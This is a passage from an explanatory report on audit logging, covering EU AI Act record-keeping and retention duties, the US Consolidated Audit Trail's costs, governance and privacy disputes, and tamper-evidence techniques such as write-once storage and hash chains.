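Article 12 governs only the system's design, so any duty to switch logging on has to come from other articles. The provider's instructions must, "where relevant", describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system accordingly. If the instructions left out logging, a deployer could follow them and still have no logs, although the provider would probably be in breach.

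### The list for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. For these systems the logs must include at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
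- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item supports the rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

If a camera at a railway station scans 200,000 people in a day and matches 40 of them to a list of wanted people, the EU AI Act requires the logs to include those 40 images. If the police stop the wrong person, an investigator can compare the image with the database entry and question whoever confirmed the match. But the Act's list of minimum log contents does not include the similarity score, the match threshold or the software version, so the investigator may be unable to tell whether a recent update caused the error.

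If the system misses a wanted person who walks past, the required records contain no image of that person. This gap is easier to defend, because closing it would mean storing the faces of the 199,960 people whom the system did not match.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search earlier footage must also document each search in the police file and show this record to the supervisory authorities on request, except for sensitive operational data.

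### Who keeps the logs, and who may read them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records they already hold under financial services law.

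Control of the logs will often depend on whose servers the system runs on. If an employer uses screening software on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the score and the software version while the employer's own system holds the pass mark and the final decision. The Act doesn't require a shared reference number, like the order numbers in the CAT, to link these records, so an investigator may have to match them by name and date.

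National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. A provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control on a reasoned request. Article 26 does not explicitly require the same of deployers, but they must cooperate with the authorities, whose general powers also cover them. Authorities can also see the provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it confidential and must delete it when they no longer need it.

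A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain information through the market surveillance authority. The Act gives the person affected by a decision no right to the logs, but Article 86 entitles them to have the deployer clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

The Commission's AI Office itself supervises some systems, including many that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data needed to check its compliance, and fine it for disobeying. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. But if a company deletes its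 logs after six months, a later retention order cannot recover them.

### Monitoring after sale and serious incidents

Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and much of it may come from deployers. For example, an employer using screening software could send the vendor monthly totals of scores and rejections, which the vendor would compare with its own test results.

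Logs also matter after a serious incident, which the Act defines to include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Hiring software that discriminates unlawfully could therefore cause a serious incident without physically harming anyone.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer learns of the incident, or ten days if someone died, or two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. A provider without good logs may not know by the deadline whether its system was involved.

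The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule would have mattered in a case like Knight Capital's, where staff changed the code on seven servers while the fault was still spreading. The article on incidents doesn't extend the six-month minimum for keeping logs, though a provider that deleted them during an investigation would find it hard to show that it was cooperating.

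### New dates and unfinished standards

The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the logging duties would have begun for Annex III systems.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

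The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The amendments did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but these articles probably have little effect before the new dates, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until then.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A vendor that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling new copies without meeting the logging requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A vendor could therefore avoid work by releasing a product early and changing it as little as possible, although most software needs updates and some of them may count as significant.

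Two standards should give providers more detail on what to log. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities for AI systems and a structure for the information. Voting on the draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) closed on 11 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by early June. The European standards bodies plan to publish their version on 14 June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025).

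The other standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is purely European and was still a draft open for comment in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it on 30 May 2027 and lists the draft as not harmonised. This matters to providers because authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the requirements it covers. If both standards appear on time, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply them. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

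### Screening 50,000 job applications a month

Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to screen 50,000 job applications a month. The software extracts facts such as years of experience from each application and scores it from 0 to 100. The retailer rejects everyone below 60. Because the software evaluates people using their personal data, the exemption for low-risk systems almost certainly does not apply.

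Article 12 does not list the fields that this kind of system must log, so the vendor has to derive them from the three purposes. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, recommends logging each output with its accompanying information and describes this as useful for all three purposes. The table shows one interpretation of the duty.

| Field | Required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time and score of each screening | Clearly | Without them, nobody can monitor what the software is doing |
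| Software version and date of each change | Clearly | They help show when the system has changed substantially |
| Errors, such as a file the software could not read | Clearly | An applicant may lose a fair chance because of one |
| Application as submitted | Arguable | It shows which inputs cause mistakes, but contains a lot of personal data |
| Facts the software extracted | Arguable | They would reveal a misreading, but overall monitoring can work without them |
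| Pass mark in force | Arguable | The retailer sets it, perhaps outside the vendor's system |
| Person who reviewed or overruled the result | Arguable | The Act lists this only for biometric identification |
| Applicant's ethnic origin | No | The Act allows strictly limited use of such data to detect bias, but does not require logging it |

Suppose an update on 1 March makes the software count parental leave as missing experience, and rejections rise from 70 to 74 per cent, or 2,000 more a month. From the fields the Act clearly requires, an investigator could see the increase and link it to the update. To identify the 2,000 people, the investigator would also need the applications and the facts the software extracted from them, or a way to run the old and new versions on the same applications.

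Suppose the retailer rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028, and she complains two years later. If both companies kept their logs for only six months, her score disappeared in July 2028. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but that documentation need not include working copies of old models. An authority could learn how the software was supposed to work, but probably not how it processed her application. The retailer's ordinary recruitment files might still hold the application and the rejection letter, but these would not show whether the software made a mistake.

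An applicant who acts within six months has a much better chance. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. She can ask for an explanation and complain to the authority, which can request the logs while they still exist. But she may have no reason to suspect a problem until other applicants report the same experience.

As with a bank's loan decisions, storage space is a poor reason to delete the records. The two companies would also need to keep old versions of the model, but that adds one copy per update rather than one per applicant.

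### Vague events, private logs and short retention

The phrase "events relevant for" in Article 12 gives providers wide discretion over what to log. A vendor could log only errors and monthly totals, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue from the article's general purposes. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so a vendor of hiring software checks its own logging before sale.

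Flexible wording can be defended as proportionate, because the same article has to cover a medical device and a program that marks exams, and a long list of fields suited to one would be useless for the other. But that argument applies mainly to inputs. The EU could have required a short common list of events, as the UN does for automated cars, and left the rest to providers. The standards may still include such a list, though following them is voluntary.

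Another weakness is that the logs stay with the companies under review. The Act requires systems to resist tampering by unauthorised outsiders, but Article 12 does not require protection against a company editing its own logs. Storing the logs centrally would create the same risk of a single huge breach as the CAT, so leaving them with the companies seems reasonable, provided that authorities can stop deletion quickly. The AI Office can now order companies to retain logs for the systems it supervises, but this helps less when nobody has noticed a fault.

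The strongest argument for the six-month minimum is data protection. Rejected applicants may not want a company to hold their applications for years, and EU law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Six months is also only a minimum, and the period has to suit the system's purpose. An authority could therefore reasonably find six months too short for hiring software where applicants have longer than that to sue. No authority has ruled on this, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

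California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, set a longer period for employers, who must keep applications and the data that such systems use or produce for at least four years. Under the EU Act, a member state could also set a longer minimum for hiring in its own law, within the limits of EU data protection rules.

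## Keeping records complete, unaltered and available

The job applicant who complains after two years finds nothing because both companies deleted their logs on schedule. An investigator can also lack a usable record because nobody made one, or because somebody later changed or removed it. Each failure needs its own remedy. Preventing edits to an archive does not ensure that every record reaches it, or that the law requires the firm to keep those records until someone asks for them.

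### Records that nobody made

A computer can easily check a record it has received, but such checks cannot find an event that a broker never reported. FINRA ran more than 152 checks on every order event that brokers reported to OATS, the main audit trail before the CAT, for a total of over 40 billion checks a day. In 2012 the SEC wrote that these checks rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, commonly because a field was missing or invalid. Brokers had to correct the rejected reports.

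Comparing two parties' reports can reveal missing records. When one broker passed an order to another, OATS looked for the second broker's report of the same order. The unmatched share of events was 0.5 per cent in the winter of 2011–12 and more than twice that over a period of about 26 months. FINRA's *OATS Compliance Daily Report Card* describes a summary that counted a firm's unmatched routes by receiving firm, so a broker could see where the mismatches occurred. Even so, the SEC found that neither firm corrected these errors.

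Firms correct errors in the CAT, at least when the failure is large. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) shows that brokers filed 648 million records of share orders late for 17 February 2026, out of about 84 billion. The error rate for orders that firms received from one another fell from 1.11 per cent at the first count to 0.02 per cent by the time regulators got the corrected data, presumably because the late reports supplied the missing half of each pair of records. For 20 February, a more ordinary day, the rate fell only from 0.036 to 0.035 per cent.

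The overall error rate for shares fell from 0.46 per cent in March (FINRA CAT, *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter*, 2026) to 0.09 per cent in July (August issue). The rate is brokers' errors divided by records processed, and late records count as errors. Late records made up more than 99 per cent of errors on 17 February, so a lower rate may only mean that brokers reported more punctually. Orders that nobody reported are missing from both the error count and the record count.

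Firms submit 94.2 per cent of corrections more than 60 days after the trade, according to a figure from the exchanges and FINRA that the SEC repeats in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), which also set the CAT's current deadlines. The exchanges and FINRA wanted to stop linking late records to their orders, since only 0.07 per cent of events needed it. On 2024's volume, that would be roughly 100 billion events. The SEC refused because even a small share of broken links could distort a study if they affected important records. FINRA CAT must therefore link late records at least once a quarter for the previous three years' trades, so an order history with broken links may later be repaired.

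Matching works only when two parties record the same event. If a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares and the broker never sends the order on, only the broker records it in the CAT. A lender or employer can easily create a second record by giving each applicant a numbered receipt. An applicant whose receipt has no entry in the log has found a gap that the firm's own checks would miss.

Sequence numbers can reveal a lost record without a second party. If a machine numbers its records 4471, 4472 and 4474, one is missing. The machine has to assign the number when the event happens, before a filter or a faulty network can drop the record, and it must never skip a number. Even then, a loss at the end of the log leaves no gap. If a program crashes and loses records 4475 to 4480, the log stops at 4474, and a program that restarts at 1 hides the loss further. To detect such losses, a second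 machine has to keep a running count, and each restart needs its own label.

The most thorough check is a trial reconstruction, in which someone who did not build the system tries to rebuild a past day's events from the records alone. The tester then compares the result with evidence from other sources, such as the exchange's confirmations for a trading firm or the letters a bank sent to applicants. The tester should start with this evidence and look for the matching log entries, because a test that starts with the log can examine only logged events.

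A test for missing records needs a fairly large sample. If one decision in 100 has no record, a sample of 20 decisions has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰), while a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

### Write-once storage

Records may need correcting, so an archive has to allow corrections without allowing secret changes. Write-once storage does this by preventing anything from being changed or erased before a set date. A firm corrects an entry by adding another, and both remain. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares write-once storage to burning a music CD, where you had to get the playlist right the first time.

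From 1997, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required US brokers to keep their electronic records only in write-once form. Brokers disliked the rule because they ran their business on systems that changed with every trade, and had to copy records to a separate write-once archive that they used for nothing else. The SEC (2022) acknowledged that its staff usually asked for records from the business systems, which were easier to search. The staff used the write-once copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

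Since May 2023, brokers have had the alternative of storing records in a system that permits changes. The rule, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), requires such a system to keep a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, with the name of the person responsible where there is one. If an employee changes an order from 5,000 shares to 500, the system must still be able to produce the original. Either kind of system must also check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately.

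Some firms wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", like the one the CFTC had adopted for futures in 2017. The SEC refused because it wanted a testable result. An examiner can change a dummy record and ask for the original, but has no equally simple way to test whether controls are appropriate.

The SEC intended the audit-trail alternative to protect records as well as write-once storage does. I expect it to be weaker against an administrator who controls both the records and their history. If that person falsifies both, a broker that has given up its separate archive has no untouched copy to compare them with.

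Write-once storage also depends on someone setting the right retention date. J.P. Morgan Securities deleted about 47 million messages from early 2018, in about 8,700 mailboxes, according to NYU Law's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*, a summary of the SEC's 2023 order. The firm's storage vendor had not applied the default retention setting to one group of e-mail addresses, NBC Chicago reported. Nobody noticed until October 2019, when staff collecting documents for legal cases found that messages were missing. Regulators in at least twelve investigations asked the firm for messages that it could not produce. The firm paid $4 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called the effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable", according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*. A test, such as trying to delete a dummy message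 from each group of addresses, would probably have exposed the fault before the firm lost any real messages.

### Hash chains

An outsider can check for tampering without trusting the firm's storage by using a hash, the kind of calculation that brokers apply to tax numbers for the CAT. In a hash chain, the input for each record's hash includes the previous record's hash, so each hash depends on all the records up to that point.

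A toy version for four sales by a trading program computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number of shares, and keeping the last three digits.

| Record | Shares sold | Calculation | Hash | Hash after changing record 2 to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 0 × 7 + 520 = 520 | 520 | 520 |
| 2 | 310 | 520 × 7 + 310 = 3,950 | 950 | 770 |
| 3 | 240 | 950 × 7 + 240 = 6,890 | 890 | 630 |
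| 4 | 475 | 890 × 7 + 475 = 6,705 | 705 | 885 |

If the firm later changes record 2 from 310 shares to 130, anyone who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 770 where the log has 950. The firm can hide the change by recalculating every hash from record 2 onwards, which takes a computer very little time. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody who has only the firm's files can tell that it was altered.

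An outsider, such as a regulator, auditor or exchange, can detect the change at once if it has kept the original final hash, 705, because the altered chain ends in 885. It doesn't need a copy of the records. If only the firm held the final hash, the firm could replace it along with everything else.

The toy calculation is far too weak for real use, because the firm could also change record 4 from 475 shares to 295 and the chain would end in 705 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long, and nobody has a practical way to find a second set of records with the same output.

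The hash protects the records only once the outsider receives it. If a firm sends it at midnight, an employee who causes a disaster at 10 a.m. has 14 hours to alter the morning's records. Citigroup's trader took about 15 minutes to notice and cancel the mistaken sale, so a useful interval would be a minute or less. Sending one SHA-256 hash a minute through a US trading session would take about 12 kilobytes of data.

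A chain is slow to check, since confirming one old record means recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, let each record's own hash be its number of shares, and combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping three digits:

- Records 1 and 2 give 520 × 7 + 310 = 3,950, so 950.
- Records 3 and 4 give 240 × 7 + 475 = 2,155, so 155.
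- Those two results give 950 × 7 + 155 = 6,805, so 805, which is called the root.

An outsider who holds the root can now check record 3 with only two other hashes, 475 and 950. They combine 240 with 475 to get 155, then 950 with 155 to get 805. The number of hashes needed grows very slowly with the number of records. It would be 40 for the roughly 611 billion events that the CAT received on an average day in 2024.

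With a real hash function, the outsider also learns almost nothing about the other records. A bank could prove that one applicant's file is unchanged without revealing anyone else's. It could also delete a file, keep its hash, and still verify the rest of the tree. But if the contents are easy to guess, as tax numbers are, someone could work them out from the hash.

Neither method shows that an entry was true or that the log was complete at the start. The logs in Khatchadourian's tests recorded a randomness setting that the software had never sent, and a hash would have preserved the error. If the trading program had never recorded its second sale, the chain would run through 520, 880 and 635 with no sign of a gap. Only a second source, such as the exchange's record of the sale, would expose the omission. A hash chain and a matching system each make up for weaknesses in the other, so a firm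 that has to convince a sceptical outsider needs both.

### Records deleted on schedule

Most laws set a minimum period for keeping records, and the periods differ enormously. The last column below is a rough judgement.

| Record | Shortest period | When someone usually asks |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the CAT | 3 years | Days to years later |
| Options market makers' quotes in the CAT | 6 months | Days to years later |
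| US brokers' own records of orders | 3 years | Days to years later |
| US brokers' daily records of trades | 6 years | Days to years later |
| Order records under MiFID II | 5 years | Days to years later |
| Logs under the EU AI Act | 6 months, or longer if the purpose requires | Months to years later |
| Fault recordings on the North American grid | 10 days | At once |
| Flight data recorder | Last 25 hours | At once after a crash |
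| Cockpit voice recorder | Last 2 hours, or 25 on new airliners | At once after a crash, days after a near miss |
| Car's crash recorder | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | Soon after a crash |

Short retention periods do little harm where the failure is obvious, provided that somebody secures the recording. But market misconduct can take years to come to light. In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao over his part in the flash crash, nearly five years after it happened. Sarao traded futures, which the CAT doesn't cover, but the delay is still useful for judging retention periods. A three-year rule would have allowed the records to be deleted in May 2013. MiFID II's five-year period would have ended in May 2015, a few weeks after the charges.

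An archive needs to keep records until investigators open a case and copy what they need, not until charges are brought. How long that takes depends on how soon someone becomes suspicious, which is hard to measure because cases that nobody suspected in time are missing from the data.

The CAT's plan required it to keep six years of searchable data. In September 2025 the SEC allowed it to delete data after five years and to use cheaper, slower storage after three. In March 2026 the SEC allowed deletion after three years, saving about $2 million a year more than the cheaper storage would. The SEC noted that the time limit for bringing federal securities fraud cases is generally five years. Authorities could therefore still prosecute a four-year-old fraud after the CAT had deleted the order records.

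The exchanges and FINRA argued that few people need old data. From January to November 2025, only 750 of 38,028 requests through one of the CAT's search tools, or 2 per cent, concerned trades more than three years old. Those requests still averaged more than two a day, and the count probably understates future demand because brokers began reporting to the CAT only in 2020, so there was little old data to search.

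The SEC's main defence is that the data will exist elsewhere, which is partly right. Exchanges must still keep their own records for five years, and brokers must keep their daily records of trades for six. But brokers must keep the information they report to the CAT for only three years as well, so both copies of an order's path between two brokers could disappear at about the same time. In the fourth year, an investigator would again have to collect separate files from each exchange and blue sheets from each broker, much as SEC staff did in 2010. SIFMA, a trade association, asked the SEC to consider keeping the old data in slow storage instead. That seems the better choice to me, because it costs little more.

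Options market makers' quotes make up about 98 per cent of the events that options exchanges report, which explains the six-month limit. An investigator who suspects manipulation through quotes made seven months earlier will have to ask the exchanges for them.

Using one retention period for all records also makes little sense within a single firm. Records of software versions, settings and approvals take up far less space than records of orders, so a firm can afford to keep them for as long as the system runs and for several years afterwards. Explaining the loss at Knight Capital required such records going back seven years.

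## Disputes over cost, privacy and security

A list of software versions costs almost nothing to keep, but the CAT, a database of every order in US shares and listed options, is expensive. When the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA first set the 2025 budget at over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

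Brokers and exchanges have fought over these costs for years, partly in court. Investors and civil-liberties groups object to the government having a record of everyone's trades at all.

### Why the cost rose

Figures in the SEC's April 2026 concept release allow a rough comparison of cost per event. The last two rows use the number of events in 2024.

| Budget | Events a year | Yearly cost | Cost per million events |
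|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | 14.6 trillion | $55.8 million | $3.82 |
| First 2025 budget | 154 trillion | $248 million | $1.61 |
| 2026 budget | 154 trillion | $156 million | $1.01 |

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in September 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". Most of the overrun came from a bad forecast of volume. There were more than ten times as many events as forecast, while the cost per event fell by more than half. At the price per event implied in 2016, the 2024 volume would have cost nearly $590 million. Critics can fairly reply that computing was getting cheaper anyway, and that someone should have asked earlier whether regulators needed all those events.

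Options quotes make up much of the extra volume, and each one costs money to receive, check and store for as long as the rules require.

Linking records adds to the cost because the central system has to search for the matching record of each hand-off, and search again when firms send corrections. Until this year, FINRA CAT linked each day's records twice, first for a provisional version and then for the final one.

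Several exchanges want to extend their daily trading hours, which the SEC expects could further increase the number of records.

### What the cuts gave up

The SEC began cutting the CAT's costs in earnest after losing a court case over its funding in July 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) describes the conditional exemptions the SEC granted that September. In December the exchanges and FINRA proposed further cuts, which would save $55 million to $73 million a year according to National Law Review's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* (2026). The SEC (2026) approved the proposal with changes on 27 March.

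Regulators lost the daily provisional data, records more than three years old, and most options market makers' quotes more than six months old. Dropping the daily provisional data seems a sensible way to save money, since regulators can still request it when a market crashes and would not have looked at most of it otherwise. Deleting the older records is harder to defend on cost, because deleting them instead of moving them to cheaper storage accounts for only about 3 per cent of the package's savings.

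Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, wrote that the SEC's November 2026 proposal would cut costs by more than $100 million a year. That figure looks like the total of the cuts already made. The proposal keeps substantially the same reporting, and changing the audit trail's owner does not by itself reduce the number of records to process.

### Who pays

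According to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?*, the exchanges and FINRA paid the full cost of building and running the CAT from 2012 until a funding model was in place. The SEC approved one, the "Executed Share Model", in September 2023. Under this model, each trade carries a small fee based on the number of shares. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange where the trade took place each owe a third. If the trade took place off the exchanges, FINRA owes the exchange's share.

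If a year's costs are $156 million and 6 trillion shares are traded that year, the fee is 2.6 cents for a trade of 1,000 shares, and each of the three pays just under a cent.

The fee depends on trades, although quotes and cancellations cause most of the cost. A market maker that sends a million quotes and trades 1,000 shares pays the same as a broker that trades 1,000 shares with one order. Charging by the message would match the fee to the cost more closely. But market makers would then pay for every quote, and they might respond by quoting less.

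Citadel Securities, a large market maker, and the American Securities Association (ASA), a trade group for regional financial firms, challenged the 2023 funding model in the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. They had a strong point about incentives, because the model let exchanges pass their third on to brokers, so the exchanges could approve a budget without paying any of it. The court struck the model down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had failed to justify this pass-through, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its ruling on hold so that the SEC could carry out an economic analysis.

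On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved a revised two-year model that also divides the cost evenly among the three parties. Its first fee on brokers covers the budget from May to December 2026, according to a FINRA filing in the Federal Register (2026). Opponents have already challenged the interim model in court. If they win before a replacement is ready, the exchanges and FINRA could have to pay the whole cost again, as they did for more than a decade.

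Formal limits on passing the cost to brokers may not achieve much, because an exchange can recover its CAT bill by charging members more for data, connections or trade execution. Competition restrains these increases to some extent, but every exchange has the same kind of bill to recover.

### Who decides

The exchanges and FINRA govern the CAT through an operating committee on which each has one vote. The committee had 27 votes in April 2026 but far fewer independent voters, because a few companies own most of the exchanges.

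| Owner | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| NYSE | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| Five other exchanges | 1 each |
| FINRA | 1 |

Cboe, Nasdaq and NYSE together had 17 votes, which would be a majority even among the 29 exchanges and associations that Legis1 counted in November. A company gains a vote whenever it opens another exchange. On every off-exchange trade, FINRA owes the third of the fee that an exchange would otherwise owe, but it has only one vote on how the money is spent. Brokers pay most of the fees but have no vote, only seats on an advisory committee.

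SIFMA (2026), the trade association for brokers and banks, asked in June for a wider advisory committee that would include retail brokers, market makers, off-exchange trading systems and security experts. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames the current structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns. Brokers can argue that people tend to spend less carefully when somebody else pays.

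The exchanges respond, with good reason, that the SEC should pay. They did not ask for the CAT, and the SEC decides what it must do. They cannot drop a feature without the SEC's permission, and the SEC has refused some of their requests, such as one to stop linking late records. In their view, the SEC has the weakest incentive to save money, because for years it could order an expensive feature without paying for it.

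### Funding through Congress

By 2026 the brokers, FINRA and several exchanges agreed that the CAT should be funded through Congress. Legis1 lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX, a newer exchange, as supporters. They were responding to the concept release, which even asked whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail", as the law firm Katten noted.

In August, Atkins told the operating committee that the SEC planned to restructure the system (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The formal proposal of 20 November would replace Rule 613 with Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report substantially the same data to the SEC "or its designee". The SEC would own the database and pay for it with money that Congress appropriates.

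The word "designee" allows the daily work to stay much the same. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep running the system, but for the SEC. Brokers would then send the same files to the same place.

Funding through Congress would still leave traders paying most of the bill. US law already requires exchanges to pay the SEC a fee on sales of securities, and the SEC adjusts the rate so that the fees match its budget. Exchanges pass this fee on to brokers, who usually pass it on to customers. If the SEC's budget included the CAT, the same fee would presumably cover it, but the cost would be divided differently among traders. The interim model charges the same for 1,000 shares at $5 as for 1,000 shares at $500. The budget fee depends on the value sold, so the seller of the $500 shares would pay a hundred times as much as the seller of the $5 shares, and the buyers would pay nothing.

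The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, argues that the current funding model for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) causes cost overruns and legal uncertainty. It recommended that the SEC add the CAT to its budget request for fiscal year 2027. Congress would then at least vote on the total cost, which no elected body does now.

*Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, advises the SEC to secure funding for the CAT before taking it over, in case Congress refuses the money. The concern is reasonable. The SEC's budget has been about $2.1 billion in recent years, and the CAT would add around 7 per cent. A Congress that wanted to weaken market surveillance could refuse the increase without voting on the CAT itself. The SEC would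 then have to shrink the database or take the money from its other work.

The timetable is also tight. In August Atkins thought the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News, and the SEC still had to assess whether it had the resources to run the CAT. The interim funding model expires in March 2028, so a delay of a few months in writing the rule or passing a budget would leave the CAT without an agreed source of funding.

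Under the proposal, the exchanges would also lose their shared control of the data they use to police their members, and would depend on the SEC for it. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for every self-regulatory organisation. Otherwise, an organisation that ran the database for the SEC could have better data than the others.

### Taking the names out

The 2016 plan would have put every customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number in the CAT. The SEC has since removed them in three steps.

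| Date | What the SEC removed or allowed the exchanges and FINRA to remove |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and individual taxpayer numbers, full dates of birth, and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals |
| January 2026 | Names, addresses and birth years of foreign individuals, identifying details of companies and authorised traders, and employer tax numbers |

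The first two steps were exemptions, which the SEC could have withdrawn. The January 2026 order wrote them into the plan and let the exchanges and FINRA delete the personal details already in the database.

Each customer still has a coded ID that links their trades at all brokers, so the CAT is not anonymous. For example, someone with access to the database might know that a neighbour bought 137 shares of a small company on the morning of 3 March. If only one ID is linked to a purchase of exactly 137 of those shares that morning, it must be the neighbour's, and searching for it brings up every order the neighbour has placed in US shares and options in the past three years. The plan allows people to use the data only for regulatory work, but that rule does not make the search impossible.

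Customer IDs still make it possible to detect schemes spread over several brokers, such as layering, with CAT data. Better Markets (2025) says that the SEC has already found misconduct that it could not have uncovered without the CAT, and attributes much of the industry's opposition to a wish to avoid scrutiny. Some benefits don't depend on identifying customers. In 2023 Jaime Lizárraga, then an SEC commissioner, listed studies of payment for order flow and of the prices customers receive among the early uses of CAT data (Lizarraga (2023), in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*).

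Names matter most in insider trading cases. Suppose 300 customers at 40 brokers bought options on a small company in the week before a takeover. With names in the CAT, an investigator could have compared all 300 at once with a list of people who knew about the deal. Now the investigator has to request the names from 40 brokers. If the investigator has the tax numbers of the bankers and lawyers on the deal, the CAT can convert them into IDs, and the investigator can check those people directly. But this will not find a banker's brother-in-law if nobody has thought to look him up.

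The requests go through electronic blue sheets, the system that regulators relied on before the CAT. PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Electronic Trading Information Submission Rule* reports the SEC's estimate that about 10,807 requests a year produce some 213,000 responses and take brokers 35,667 hours. That is the work of about 17 full-time staff across the industry, so the direct cost is small. The estimate excludes the investigators' time, the days they spend waiting, and the risk that a broker's employee tips off the customer.

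SIFMA, which represents brokers, wants the SEC to retire blue sheets as a redundant system, but has also pressed for less personal data in the CAT. If the SEC did both, it would need another quick way to identify customers. A search tool that obtained one customer's name from the broker on request, and recorded who asked and why, would probably satisfy most of both demands.

### Davidson v. Atkins

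Some critics object to collecting the data at all, even without names. In April 2024, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, sued the SEC in federal court in Texas, represented by lawyers from the New Civil Liberties Alliance. The case is now called Davidson v. Atkins; Atkins is the current SEC chairman.

The plaintiffs claim that Congress never authorised a database of this kind or approved money for it. They also argue that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, because the government collects the trades of millions of people without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. They rely on the First Amendment as well, since a person's investments can reveal beliefs and associations.

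The SEC's best defence on the Fourth Amendment is the "third-party doctrine". In 1976 the Supreme Court held in United States v. Miller that a customer has no constitutional claim to privacy in records held by a bank, because the customer gave the bank the information. An investor likewise gives each order to a broker, and the industry has long had to keep records for regulators.

The plaintiffs' best precedent is Carpenter v. United States (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's mobile phone location records, even though the phone company holds them. The Court relied on how much such records reveal and how completely they track a person. A three-year list of all a person's trades at every broker is more like those records than like one bank's statements. But people carry phones everywhere and cannot easily avoid doing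 so, while people who trade shares have chosen to enter a regulated market.

Removing names weakened the plaintiffs' case but did not end it, because the SEC can still identify a person from an ID with one request to a broker. If Congress paid for the CAT each year under the November 2026 proposal, it would be harder to argue that the SEC had bypassed Congress. But brokers would then send everyone's trades directly to a government agency, which would make the claim about searches simpler to state. The ASA welcomed the proposal even though it also opposes the government surveillance, and a change of owner would do little for investors who care only about privacy.

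### One database as a target

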